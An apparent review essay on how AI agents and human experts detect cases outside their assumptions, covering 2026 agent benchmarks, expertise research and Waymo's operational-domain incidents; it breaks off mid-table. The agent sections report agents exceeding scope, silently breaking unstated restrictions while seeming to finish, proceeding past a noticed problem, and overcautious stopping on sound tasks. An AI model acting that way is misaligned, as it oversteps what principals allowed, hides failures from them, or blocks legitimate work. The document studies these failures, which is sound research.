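*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the task and its surroundings fixed and varies only the wording of the instruction. It covers 69 routine software operations jobs, such as deleting an old branch of code, restarting a service or silencing an alert. Each job has one safe action and is based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or a tool's documented behavior. Each instruction has 32 wordings, which combine four levels of clarity about what to do, four levels of clarity about which object to do it to, and two levels of how far a mistake would spread. The clearest wording names the exact object, while the vaguest uses a phrase like "the old one" when several objects would fit.

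They gave the resulting 2,208 prompts to five combinations of a model and a harness, the software that gives a model its instructions and tools and carries out the actions it chooses. The agents worked without anyone confirming individual actions.

The agent changed the wrong object or did more than the job required in 27% to 46% of all runs, and in 56% to 68% of the runs in which it took any action, depending on the combination. Vagueness about the object hurt performance most. When the instruction named the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs with an action were right and went no further than necessary, compared with 8.6% at the vaguest level.

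The possible damage made almost no difference to how often agents acted. They acted in 65.5% of runs when the operation touched only a contained system and in 64.0% when it touched a shared or live one. This matches the finding of Liu and colleagues that agents are no more careful when an action changes something. But agents exceeded the intended scope most often on the two kinds of job that work through shared controls, such as traffic routing and alerts. They did so in 60% and 77% of runs on those jobs, compared with 14% to 38% on the other seven kinds.

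When agents did stop, they rarely refused. They either asked a question or ended with a plan or an analysis. They asked more often as the object became vaguer, but not as the stakes rose. Ji and colleagues explain that an agent that sees three old branches can ask which one the user means, while an agent warned that the consequences could spread knows that something is dangerous but has no missing detail to ask about. This explanation is useful for the kettle case because a refund request for a recalled kettle has no missing detail either.

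Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, studied research agents, which search the web or scientific papers and write long reports with citations. To find out what people leave out of their questions, they had three junior researchers use such an agent for two weeks and compared their first questions with the versions they ended up asking. Of the 176 first questions that the researchers later added to, 45% had lacked the scope, such as a period or a country, 37% the right technical term, and 33% a preference about the answer. Wen and colleagues then removed the same kinds of information from questions in three existing benchmarks and gave both versions to three agents.

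Leaving even one detail out of a question made the agents' reports significantly worse at meeting the user's original need. The cited evidence still supported the reports about as well as before, so checking the citations would not have revealed the problem. The agents often didn't recognize that a question lacked something important, and when they did, they often went ahead without asking the user. Their searches also drew less on the user's words and more on what the model had learned in training, and they filled the gap with a typical answer.

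### Restrictions that the principal never stated

The instructions in these studies mostly leave out what the user wants, whereas the shop owner's rule leaves out a limit. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to her problem because it treats limits separately from goals and context. It adapts 48 computer tasks, such as setting file permissions, transcribing audio and summarizing access logs. Each task has a complete set of instructions and six incomplete versions, in which the goal, the context or the restrictions are either ambiguous or missing. Five models, each in four harnesses, attempted every version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

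Huang and colleagues record separately whether the agent finished the task and whether it followed the restrictions. They judge every version by the complete instructions, including restrictions the agent never saw.

| Instructions | Finished | Kept to the restrictions | Both | Both, if the agent's questions had been answered (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
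| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Restrictions ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Restrictions missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the instructions left out the goal, agents mostly failed to finish the task, which their principals would notice. Agents that were not given the restrictions finished as often as those with complete instructions, but they broke a restriction in more than 95% of runs, and no run both finished the task and kept to the restrictions. A principal who looked only at the finished work would see no difference from a run with complete instructions.

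In a scheduling task, the complete instructions forbid access to certain material. One incomplete version forbids only clearly secret material, and a tool's description presents protected profiles as resources for the job. Another omits the prohibition from the request. A careful person might have questioned some of these tools and used others without hesitation. The zero therefore reflects both failures to recognize a doubtful step and limits that nobody could have guessed. When the restrictions were merely ambiguous, the agent had some guidance but still broke them in more than half of the runs.

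Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs. For the last column, whenever an agent asked a question, Huang and colleagues replaced that run's result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete instructions. This is a generous estimate because it assumes that the user would have supplied everything missing. Even so, answers would have helped mainly when goals were missing. Agents rarely asked about missing restrictions, because they could finish without knowing them.

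Models' success with complete instructions was a poor predictor of their success with incomplete ones. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna outperformed the other three models when instructions were complete but ranked fourth and fifth on average when they were incomplete. The effect of the harness also varied by model. Switching from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised one DeepSeek model's average success by 8.6 points and lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1.

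### Getting an agent to ask

How often an agent asks the user a question depends on both the harness and the model. Ji and colleagues found that the same model, Codex-5.1-mini, asked in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another, where it tended to produce dry runs instead. They suspect, but have not tested, that the first harness makes asking an obvious option. DeepSeek-v4 asked in only 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% or 44.5%, depending on the harness.

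Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, measured how much asking questions helps agents. They took tasks that agents had already completed at least in part and deleted one or two details from the instructions. They then ran agents on the altered tasks and classified a missing detail as critical if every attempt failed, or benign if agents reliably guessed it. This gave 285 tasks. They compared agents with and without a tool for questioning a simulated user, played by a language model that knew the deleted details and would not help with anything else.

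Claude Opus 4.5 had solved the original versions of all 100 tasks that involve calling outside services, each in at least one of three attempts. When details were missing, it solved 47%, which rose to 78% when it could ask questions. The chance to ask raised GPT-5.2 from 42% to 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 39% to 71%. Both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 asked about 1.7 questions per attempt and Sonnet 4.5 about 0.8. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 rose from 69% to 91%, while Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have come out since, so the individual figures are less interesting than how much the models differed.

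A judge model found needless questions in 38% of the GPT-5.2 attempts that included any question, compared with 8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Each needless question interrupts someone and delays the work until the answer arrives. Pu and colleagues didn't measure these effects, but they tested whether agents take them into account. They added a note to Sonnet 4.5's instructions that described the user either as waiting for questions or as very busy and not to be disturbed over minor details. Over 300 attempts, the agent asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy one 124. Its average score for partial progress was 64.9% with the waiting user and 56.0% with the busy one. The 142 extra questions raised the score by 8.9 points, about half as much per question as the first 124.

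The agent also chose sensibly which questions to drop. It asked about once per attempt when the missing detail was critical and the user was waiting, and about once in five attempts when the detail was easy to guess and the user was busy. That is encouraging for an owner who wants few interruptions, but it depends on the agent knowing that a detail is missing. Pu and colleagues noticed that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could be worse than deleting it, since agents often made a confident wrong guess from the vague phrase but may stop and ask when the detail is absent. The owner's $200 rule is worse than a vague phrase because it seems complete.

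Instructions to be careful have had mixed results. Liu and colleagues added a short policy to the instructions of three models, directing them to check that a request is unambiguous, consistent and achievable, to take particular care with actions that can't be undone, and to refuse or ask if any check failed.

| Model | Policy | Sound tasks right | Flawed tasks right | Both | Stopped on a sound task |
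|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | No | 91.7% | 44.0% | 40.1% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Yes | 84.7% | 75.1% | 62.9% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | No | 86.9% | 43.0% | 36.9% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | 87.6% | 67.0% | 58.2% | 9.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | No | 76.1% | 79.0% | 59.1% | 18.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Yes | 56.4% | 92.9% | 51.2% | 40.7% |

The policy helped the two models that had acted too readily, and it also made them somewhat better at telling flawed tasks from sound ones. Opus 4.7 was already cautious, and the policy made it stop on two in five sound tasks without making it better at telling the two kinds apart. Liu and colleagues wrote the policy with their eight kinds of flaw in mind, so the gains show what happens when the principal knows roughly what may go wrong. A milder sentence, which a careful owner might write without that knowledge, produced smaller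 gains for the same two models and also lowered Opus 4.7's score to 55.5%.

A more selective approach is to estimate how unsure the model is about the user's intent and ask only when the uncertainty is high. Pu and colleagues cite one such method, by Zhang and Choi, and report that it doubled the gains from clarification while asking about only 10% of ambiguous cases. Zhang and Choi tested it on question answering, translation and judging whether one sentence follows from another. In these tasks the model has to weigh several readings, whereas the refund rule has only one reading that matters.

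Another approach is to take part of the decision away from the agent, as Victor Ojewale and Suresh Venkatasubramanian propose in *Designing for Doubt* (2026). According to Liu and colleagues, they argue that evaluating agents only on task completion biases them towards compliance. Before each tool call, a checkpoint looks for a gap in the specification, the verification or the agent's authority. If it finds one, it blocks the call and sends it for a question, a limited check or a handover to a person. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this on 144 scenarios. Unlike a prompt, a checkpoint still works when the model notices a problem but finds a reason to go ahead, as GPT-5.4 did with the embargoed file. Each kettle refund would probably pass, though, unless somebody added a check on how many refunds share a cause.

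## Studies of how human experts notice that a case does not fit

Liu and colleagues tested only agents, but psychologists have spent decades studying how experienced people deal with cases that don't fit, mostly in fire stations, cockpits and hospitals.

### Patterns that carry expectations

In the 1980s the US Army funded a study of firefighters to learn how people make life-and-death decisions in seconds. For *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco (1988) interviewed 26 officers, who had 23 years of experience on average, about 32 difficult incidents. They expected to hear about hard choices, but Klein (2011) recalls in *Insight* that one commander could not think of a single decision he had made in 12 years of command. The man told Klein that he just followed procedures and that nobody had written them down.

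The researchers identified 156 points where an officer could have done something else. At 127 of them, the officer had recognized the situation as typical and taken the typical action. Most of these decisions took less than a minute.

Klein and colleagues called their account the recognition-primed decision model. Suppose a commander sees smoke coming from the back of a family house and recognizes a kitchen fire. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025) explains that the pattern brings to mind which cues to watch, which goals make sense, what should happen next, and what people usually do. Here the usual action is to send a crew through the house with a hose to drive the fire outwards. The commander imagines the action before ordering it and changes it if he foresees a problem. If events don't match his expectations, he reassesses the situation and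 looks for more information.

In one of the incidents, a commander led his men into a burning house, found what seemed to be the source of the fire at the back, and sprayed it. The water had less effect than he expected, so he backed off and tried again. Meanwhile the house was becoming very hot and quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out. The main fire was in the basement, and the floor collapsed within a minute of his order.

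The commander credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues infer that he reacted to a mismatch between this fire and the ones he knew, in which heat, noise and the effect of water went together. He went through all three steps of recognition, though his conclusion in the middle step was only that something was wrong. Another commander had a more precise expectation of white smoke, a sign that water is putting the fire out. After about 30 seconds without any, he began to doubt that he knew where the fire was.

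In Klein's account, when events don't match an expert's expectations, it suggests that the expert has misread the situation. Similarly, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov doubted a missile warning in 1983 partly because it showed fewer missiles than he expected in a real attack.

The interviews offer many ideas about how experts notice trouble but little evidence of how often they do. Only three of the 156 decision points involved a mismatch that made the officer rethink, and nobody knows how many mismatches the officers overlooked. The officers chose the incidents themselves, and only five of the 32 included a disappointing outcome. Fatal mistakes may be missing from the sample, since a commander who stayed in that house a minute longer might not have lived to describe it. Thirteen of the incidents had happened more than a year before the interview, and Klein and colleagues did not formally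 check whether different researchers would classify the same decision the same way. They treat the officers' explanations as indirect evidence with its own biases.

Experts can also overlook an assumption when they imagine an action. One commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman lying on the supports of a highway sign. The standard harness would have been dangerous, so he pictured his men sliding a firefighter's ladder belt under her, buckling it and lifting her by a rope, and he saw no problem. But a ladder belt is sized to fit over a firefighter's heavy coat, and she was slender and wore a thin sweater. He realized this only when she began to slip through the belt, and a ladder crew below caught her.

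### Keeping or dropping an interpretation

The recognition model covers the moment when an expert sizes up a situation. Gary Klein later proposed, with Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman, the Data-Frame Theory, which covers what people do with an interpretation once they have it. A frame is a structure that explains the data and guides the search for more. People fit data into a frame and also change the frame to fit the data. *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* calls this the sensemaking theory that has caught on most among researchers who study decisions in natural settings.

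People construct a frame, elaborate it as details arrive, question it when data clash with it, and sometimes replace it. The commander in the burning house started with the frame that the fire was at the back. When the water did little, he kept that frame and sprayed again. He gave it up only when the heat and the silence didn't fit either, and he had no other frame to replace it.

According to Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, experts and novices do all of this in the same way, and both question a frame when the data are "sufficiently incongruent" with it. That phrase doesn't specify how much incongruence is enough. People can often explain an odd fact away, as some models did with the conflicting location records in *AGENTABSTAIN*.

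Klein's story of a US Navy pilot shows how long a frame can persist. Doug Harrington was an instructor on the F-4, a jet whose two crew members sit one behind the other. He landed on aircraft carriers by lining up the plane's nose with the centre line of the deck. Then he moved to the A-6, whose crew sit side by side. On his first approach, the officer guiding him from the deck kept telling him to come right. The plane looked perfectly lined up to Harrington, so he ignored the advice, and the officer waved him off. He made six poor landings that day and nearly lost his flying career.

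That night the officer had Harrington hold up a thumb, close one eye, line the thumb up with a vertical line in the room, and then move his head a foot and a half sideways. The thumb no longer lined up, and Harrington saw at once what he had been doing wrong.

His method had been sound for years because an F-4 pilot sits on the plane's centre line. He knew his seat had moved but had dismissed the difference as too small to matter. Nothing he saw from the cockpit violated his expectations, and the contrary evidence came from someone standing elsewhere.

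### Experiments on missed signs

Interview studies mostly cover cases in which somebody eventually noticed the problem. In an experiment, researchers can plant a sign that the case does not fit and count how many people miss it.

*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes the background to one such experiment, a series of fatal airline crashes in which pilots didn't apply their training. Steve Casner, a NASA psychologist, and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, published the results in 2013. They put 18 airline pilots through three emergencies that pilots regularly practise, including an aerodynamic stall. The pilots' responses were correct and similar when an emergency came as it did in training, but less appropriate and widely varied when the same emergency came unexpectedly.

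The pilots knew how to handle a stall but had trouble recognizing one and choosing the response without a cue. Pilots usually know what is coming in a training session, so they practise responding far more than recognizing. Those who practise with unpredictable and varied scenarios do better when something unexpected happens, at least in a simulator. However, these emergencies were familiar to the pilots and their airlines, and one that nobody had anticipated would presumably have been harder.

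In a 2013 study by Trafton Drew and colleagues at Harvard, described in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, 24 experienced radiologists each searched five CT scans for lung nodules, small spots that may be cancer. Each scan had 100 to 500 images and an average of ten nodules. The researchers had added a picture of a gorilla to the last scan. It was 48 times the size of an average nodule and faded in and out over five images. Twenty of the radiologists didn't report it, though eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

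Psychologists call this inattentional blindness, a failure at the first step of recognition. The eye tracker showed only that the radiologists had looked at the gorilla, just as the logs in *AGENTABSTAIN* show only that the agent received a sign.

The effect of expertise on this blindness varies. *The invisible 800-pound gorilla* notes that none of the novices in Drew's study saw the gorilla, and that skilled basketball players are more likely than beginners to spot a person in a gorilla suit walking through a game. But its own study found that expertise can also make people miss more, possibly because someone who knows exactly what matters for a task is better at ignoring everything else.

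Missing a gorilla in a scan isn't a medical mistake, because the gorilla doesn't affect the patient's health. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* found only five papers that tested for inattentional blindness in radiology, some of which used medically important findings, such as a large breast mass. It also reports that radiologists who notice one abnormality become less likely to notice others. An agent that has just confirmed that a kettle is faulty may similarly miss other problems because it has found what it was looking for.

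Chess players can miss a better move because they know a good one. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Why good thoughts block better ones*, studied this as an example of the Einstellung effect, in which familiar features of a problem trigger an idea that prevents people from finding a better one. They gave strong players a position that could be won either by the smothered mate, a well-known pattern in which a knight checkmates a king hemmed in by its own pieces, or by a quicker but less familiar method.

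The researchers asked for the fastest win, but once players had seen the smothered mate, they seemed unable to find the quicker one. Scientific American's *How Psychologists Study the Einstellung Effect in Chess* describes the control, an almost identical board with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Players found the quicker solution on that board, so they had the skill, but the familiar answer had kept them from using it.

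Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010), in *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect*, report eye-movement evidence that chess players' first idea directed their attention towards information consistent with it and away from other information, even while they believed they were looking for alternatives. An AI agent asked to consider whether anything is unusual could fail in the same way if its first reading of the case determines where it looks.

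In *Inflexibility of experts*, a companion paper from 2008, the familiar solution lowered experts' performance to about the level of players three standard deviations weaker, but the effect was smaller in more expert players. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The mechanisms and boundary conditions of the Einstellung effect in chess*, found that the effect also depended on whether the familiar move was good. All the experts avoided a familiar move that was a blunder. When the move was good but not the best available, players who chose it kept looking at it throughout. The kettle refund is more like the good move, because it follows the rule and pleases the customer.

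The last experiment concerns doctors who had to act while they worked out what was wrong. Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll (2009), in *The dynamics of action-oriented problem solving*, used data on 39 anaesthesia residents, doctors still in specialist training, who treated a simulated patient with a breathing problem. The residents worked in a full operating room with a computer-controlled mannequin. Their behavior fell into four types:

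- **Stalled.** These doctors came up with 1.5 diagnoses on average and tried about one treatment or test.
- **Fixated.** They quickly settled on a plausible but wrong diagnosis and stuck to it despite evidence against it.
- **Vagabonding.** They jumped from one diagnosis to the next without testing or treating any of them thoroughly.
- **Adaptive.** They considered several diagnoses and tested them as they went.

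The fixated doctors kept a frame too long, while the vagabonding doctors dropped each one too soon. An agent that questioned every routine case would make the same mistake as the vagabonding doctors. Rudolph collected the data for a dissertation, *Into the big muddy and out again*, which traces the failures to limits in reflection, communication and doctors' ability to detect their own errors, not to a lack of technical knowledge. The 2009 paper explains the four types with a computer model of how acting, interpreting and forming new diagnoses affect each other. The researchers developed the model from data on the same 39 doctors, so it still needs to be tested on others.

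*On Reducing Fixation Errors*, from the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF), lists three kinds of fixation. People may consider only one explanation, consider every explanation except the right one, or believe that everything is fine and not acknowledge a problem. Failing to notice that a case does not fit is the third kind. The simulated patient visibly had trouble breathing, so this experiment tested for wrong explanations more than for failure to notice a problem.

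The researchers in these experiments knew the right answer, so they could count misses, which isn't possible with interviews. But the settings were narrow, and the few participants knew they were being tested. The experiments also provide little evidence about false alarms, such as how often an airline pilot would suspect a stall in normal flight.

### When an expert's judgment deserves trust

Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for demonstrating errors in human judgment, and Klein, who had spent his career admiring experts, tried for several years to settle when people should trust expert intuition. They found that they mostly agreed. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) gives two conditions for trusting it. The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn them.

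Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers went through specific cases with them and identified cues that had not yet appeared in the medical literature, a few of which were the opposite of the signs in adults. Stock pickers don't meet the first condition, because a stock's price already reflects any public information that would predict its future price. Firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has unexpectedly lost its heat shielding don't meet the second, however experienced they are.

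Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century physician who accurately predicted which patients would develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues and didn't wash his hands between patients, so he was spreading the disease himself. The refund agent's feedback is misleading in a similar way, because each buyer of a recalled kettle thanks it for the $60, while the loss appears later in accounts the agent may never see.

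Kahneman and Klein only partly accept the common claim that true experts know when they don't know. People in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes, such as weather forecasters and engineers, tend to refuse questions outside their field. But skill is usually uneven, which they call fractionated expertise. An auditor may be expert at checking unpaid invoices and much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Both professionals and observers find it hard to tell where the skill ends. People who lack the skill don't know that they lack it, and may feel as sure as experts do.

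Kahneman and Klein suggest that experts notice an anomaly by detecting that something in the outside situation breaks a pattern. To judge whether their own intuition is sound, they would have to detect patterns in their own thinking, which even experts don't seem to be good at. Confidence often reflects how consistent the available information is, and a small amount of poor information can be very consistent. If the same is true of language models, which is a guess, asking an agent how sure it is of a refund will be less informative than asking what it expected to see that morning and whether it saw it.

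### Expectations that can fail, in machines

An expectation can reveal an unforeseen case only if someone holds it before the case arrives and it is specific enough to turn out false. The expectation of white smoke within 30 seconds meets both conditions. So does "Complaints will be about faulty goods", but the recall doesn't violate it.

Engineers have tested the mechanism mainly in small simulated worlds. The pogo-stick agent, which checked its predictions, detected changes much more reliably than a detector that saw only images. This supports the mechanism fairly well, though the agent knew every rule of its world. OTACON, the smart-home system that reports surprising readings, usually missed the loss of a room's sensors. In both tests, the systems' expectations were about the environment, not about what a principal had assumed.

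There is less evidence about agents built on language models. *AGENTABSTAIN*, *AM-BENCH* and *LHAW* don't compare agents that write down their expectations before they act with agents that don't. Liu and colleagues came closest by adding a policy to their agents' instructions, but the researchers chose the checks it listed. A closer test would have half the agents state what must be true for the request to make sense and what they would see if it were false. Researchers could then plant a flaw and count misses and false alarms in both halves.

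The owner could also look for such expectations herself before handing over the work. Kahneman and Klein recommend the premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each member takes two minutes to write down why. The premise is that people think of more criticisms when they treat failure as certain. An agent with broad knowledge of shops could do the same with her refund rule, and might well come up with a recall or a fraud ring, either of which would break her assumption that complaints are unrelated.

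If complaints are unrelated and the shop normally gets three a month about the kettle, three or more should arrive on the same day about once in 18 years. On the morning of the recall, an agent that expected this would stop at the third kettle, having paid out $120. If the shop had 100 products with the same complaint rate, the agent would raise a false alarm about once every nine weeks.

Kahneman and Klein agree that an algorithm should replace human judgment only where changing conditions are unlikely to make the algorithm obsolete, and that someone must keep monitoring its performance and its surroundings. They also cite evidence that people become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm makes the decisions.

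## Field evidence from automated driving

Companies that run self-driving cars have to write down many of their assumptions, because regulators approve a car for stated conditions and expect it to notice when it leaves them. Here the software is the agent, the company is the principal, and the stated conditions are part of the authorization.

### The domain on paper

SAE International's engineering standard J3016 defines a driving automation system's operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which the system is designed to function. These include limits on weather, place and time of day, and road or traffic features that must be present or absent. ISO 34503, an international standard for describing ODDs, sorts their attributes into scenery (such as road types and junctions), environmental conditions (such as rain and light) and dynamic elements (such as other traffic).

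Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, set out its approved domain for California in *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing to the state's utilities commission.

| Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | Freeways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots, driveways | – |
| Speed | All speed limits | – |
| Weather | All rain, fog and other conditions | Widespread snow or ice on the road |
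| Time | Day and night | – |
| Place | Mapped areas of Northern and Southern California | Everywhere else |

A car can leave this domain only by crossing the edge of the map or meeting widespread snow or ice. Waymo can also impose tighter limits at certain times, on certain roads or in certain weather. If a car meets conditions outside the current limits, Waymo has designed it to be able to reach a "minimal risk condition", which usually means pulling over and stopping.

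A boundary check can catch little when the domain is this broad. The list of conditions is also open-ended. California's legal definition of an operational design domain (ODD) ends with "other domain constraints", and SAE's is not limited to the conditions it names. A program can check only for conditions that someone has specified, such as snow.

### Turning heavy rain into a test

A program cannot compare a sensor reading with a word like "heavy", so a written condition has to become a number. In a working draft of rules for automated shuttles, the European Commission (2021) asked for the maximum rainfall under an official definition, the maximum depth of water a vehicle may drive through, the minimum visibility in fog, and the maximum wind speed.

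Suppose a company sets its limit at 10 mm of rain an hour. To build a test, its engineers would have to:

1. Choose a source. A sensor behind the windscreen can estimate rainfall from the drops on the glass, and a weather service can supply radar readings.
2. Choose a period. Ten minutes of rain at 30 mm an hour brings only 5 mm, so it passes a test on the hourly total and fails one on the current rate.
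3. Allow for error. If the sensor can read 20% too low, the software must react to a reading of 8 to catch all rain at the limit. If the sensor can also read 20% too high, the software will sometimes react to real rainfall of only 6.7 mm an hour.
4. Choose a response, such as slowing down, pulling over or refusing new trips.

The engineers can measure this test's misses and false alarms with a good rain gauge. But rainfall is only an indirect measure of danger, because water can stay in an underpass after the rain has stopped. That is a reason to list depth separately. Depth is harder to measure because a camera shows only the water's surface, but a car with a detailed map could estimate it by comparing the height of the water's edge with the stored height of the road.

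### Rules for the edge of the domain

UN Regulation 157 covers lane-keeping systems that steer and brake on motorways while a person stays available to take over. The amendments in force since January 2023 require the system to recognize every situation in which it has to give back control, and the manufacturer to declare what kinds of situation those are (UNECE, *UN Regulation No. 157*, 2023). In such a situation, the system issues a transition demand, a warning that tells the driver to take over. If the driver doesn't respond, the system brings the car to a stop, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins.

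For an event known in advance, such as the end of the motorway, the demand has to come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 m in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows for this maneuver, takes another 163 m, so the demand must come more than half a kilometer ahead.

When an event is not known in advance, the system must issue the demand as soon as it detects the event. The regulation describes such events as unknown in advance but very likely to happen, and its examples are roadworks, bad weather, an approaching emergency vehicle, missing lane markings and a load falling from a truck. The rule's drafters expected these events, even though the driver of a particular car doesn't expect them on a particular day. The duty to recognize "every" situation therefore in practice means recognizing the declared ones.

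According to GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a site that tracks vehicle regulations, a 2025 supplement allows the system to make regular lane changes only on roads where it is possible to assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. This condition depends on what the system can do rather than on the type of road, so it could exclude a road for a reason that nobody listed.

The UN's vehicle forum adopted rules for fully driverless systems on June 24, 2026. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first such international rules. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that their system poses no unreasonable risk. According to the session reports collected by GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts relied more on these requirements and on in-service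 monitoring than on pass/fail tests. ERTICO, in an article with the same title (2026), expected the rules to take effect in late July 2026.

The law firm Sidley explains in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) that manufacturers would have to describe the operational design domain, investigate safety-relevant events on the road, report them to the authorities and use them to revise the list of hazards. A safety case covers the hazards its writers thought of, and monitoring can add others, but only after a car has met them.

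California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has also revised its rules. According to a California State Assembly hearing paper, the changes include more data collection, new requirements for remote operation and a power for police to issue notices of noncompliance. These notices could become a record of missed cases that doesn't depend on the companies.

### How a car can tell that it has left

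In the simplest method, the company removes roads from the map or suspends trips when a forecast is bad, so the car doesn't have to recognize the hazard. This works for any hazard that someone knows about beforehand. Sensor self-checks look for problems with the car's own sensors, such as a dirty lens or a camera and a radar that disagree about the car ahead. They can detect impaired sensing, but not that a car with working sensors is somewhere it shouldn't be.

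A scene monitor classifies sensor data and compares the result with the list of attributes. To check Waymo's only weather limit, the monitor would have to detect snow and determine whether it is "widespread". Out-of-distribution scores do not require a list, but they have the weaknesses found in laboratory tests.

All these methods need very low false alarm rates. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, or 100,000 hours at an average of 20 mph, in October 2025, when the US road-safety regulator NHTSA opened an investigation with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). If a monitor checked the scene ten times a second and raised a false alarm once in a million checks, the fleet would make 3,600 needless stops a week. Detectors on photograph benchmarks are usually compared at a much higher false alarm rate, 5%.

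Waymo publishes its crash rates alongside those of human drivers. But its operating domain statement and recall reports don't include how often its cars fail to recognize the limits of that domain or stop for no reason, so the public record of these errors consists mainly of individual incidents.

Even a perfect scene monitor would check only the attributes listed in the car's operating domain. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* mentions that Waymo's cars disrupted traffic during San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks. Nighttime, city streets and July weather are all inside the domain, but it has no attribute for a large crowd going home at the same time, so the monitor could not have flagged such a crowd.

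### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo had planned for dark traffic signals. Its cars treat them as four-way stops and sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing. A passer-by could not tell whether a stopped car was waiting for an answer or unable to make sense of the junction.

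Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. They depended on requests coming in slowly enough for people to answer them. If 20 people each need a minute per request, they can answer 1,200 an hour. At 600 requests an hour, few cars wait long. At 1,800, the queue grows by 600 an hour, and after an hour a car that has just stopped will wait 30 minutes. The proofs about agents that ask a mentor don't cover this, because they assume the mentor always answers.

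The kettle recall has the same structure. Waymo had foreseen individual dark signals, just as the owner's rule covered individual $60 refunds, and both times the trouble came from many events with one cause. Each car detected its dark signal and drew a reasonable conclusion about its own junction. The number of requests from the whole fleet showed that an assumption had failed, but no car could see that number from the street. An analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, and that clearing them may be difficult under an approach that treats each vehicle as independent.

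People eventually recognized the problem. Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and brought them back in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark signals more decisively. The company is also revising its confirmation procedure to suit its larger fleet, which should help when something other than an outage causes a rush of requests.

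### Stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed down for such buses but then moved off while children could still be crossing. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had features to keep a car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. After a release dated August 20 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do, cars that were yielding to a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on to clear the road.

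The developers had foreseen both the stopped bus and the blocked bus, but not that a change to the prediction software would make one look like the other. The cars detected the red lights, since they had begun to stop, but then drew the wrong conclusion. The naval ship simulated by Jones and colleagues at least had a conflict between duties as a sign of trouble. Waymo's software resolved its conflict by ranking the duties, and the car detected nothing unusual.

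As in the power cut, people noticed the pattern by looking at many cars together. Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known event on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. Engineers found the cause in October while studying a rise in such events. Waymo corrected the software in all affected vehicles between November 5 and 17, and recalled 3,067 vehicles in December. It counted 12 police citations and no collisions from this behavior.

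Waymo's remedy did not end the school bus violations. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether it had worked, because most of the incidents in the agency's earlier investigation had happened after November 17, 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. NHTSA has not yet established whether the later incidents have the same cause. If they don't, Waymo fixed one of the cars' mistaken conclusions but not others.

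### Flooded roads, closed lanes and a hidden officer

Four recalls from 2026, two of them over closed freeway lanes, show other ways for recognition to fail.

| Situation | What the car took in | What it did |
|---|---|---|
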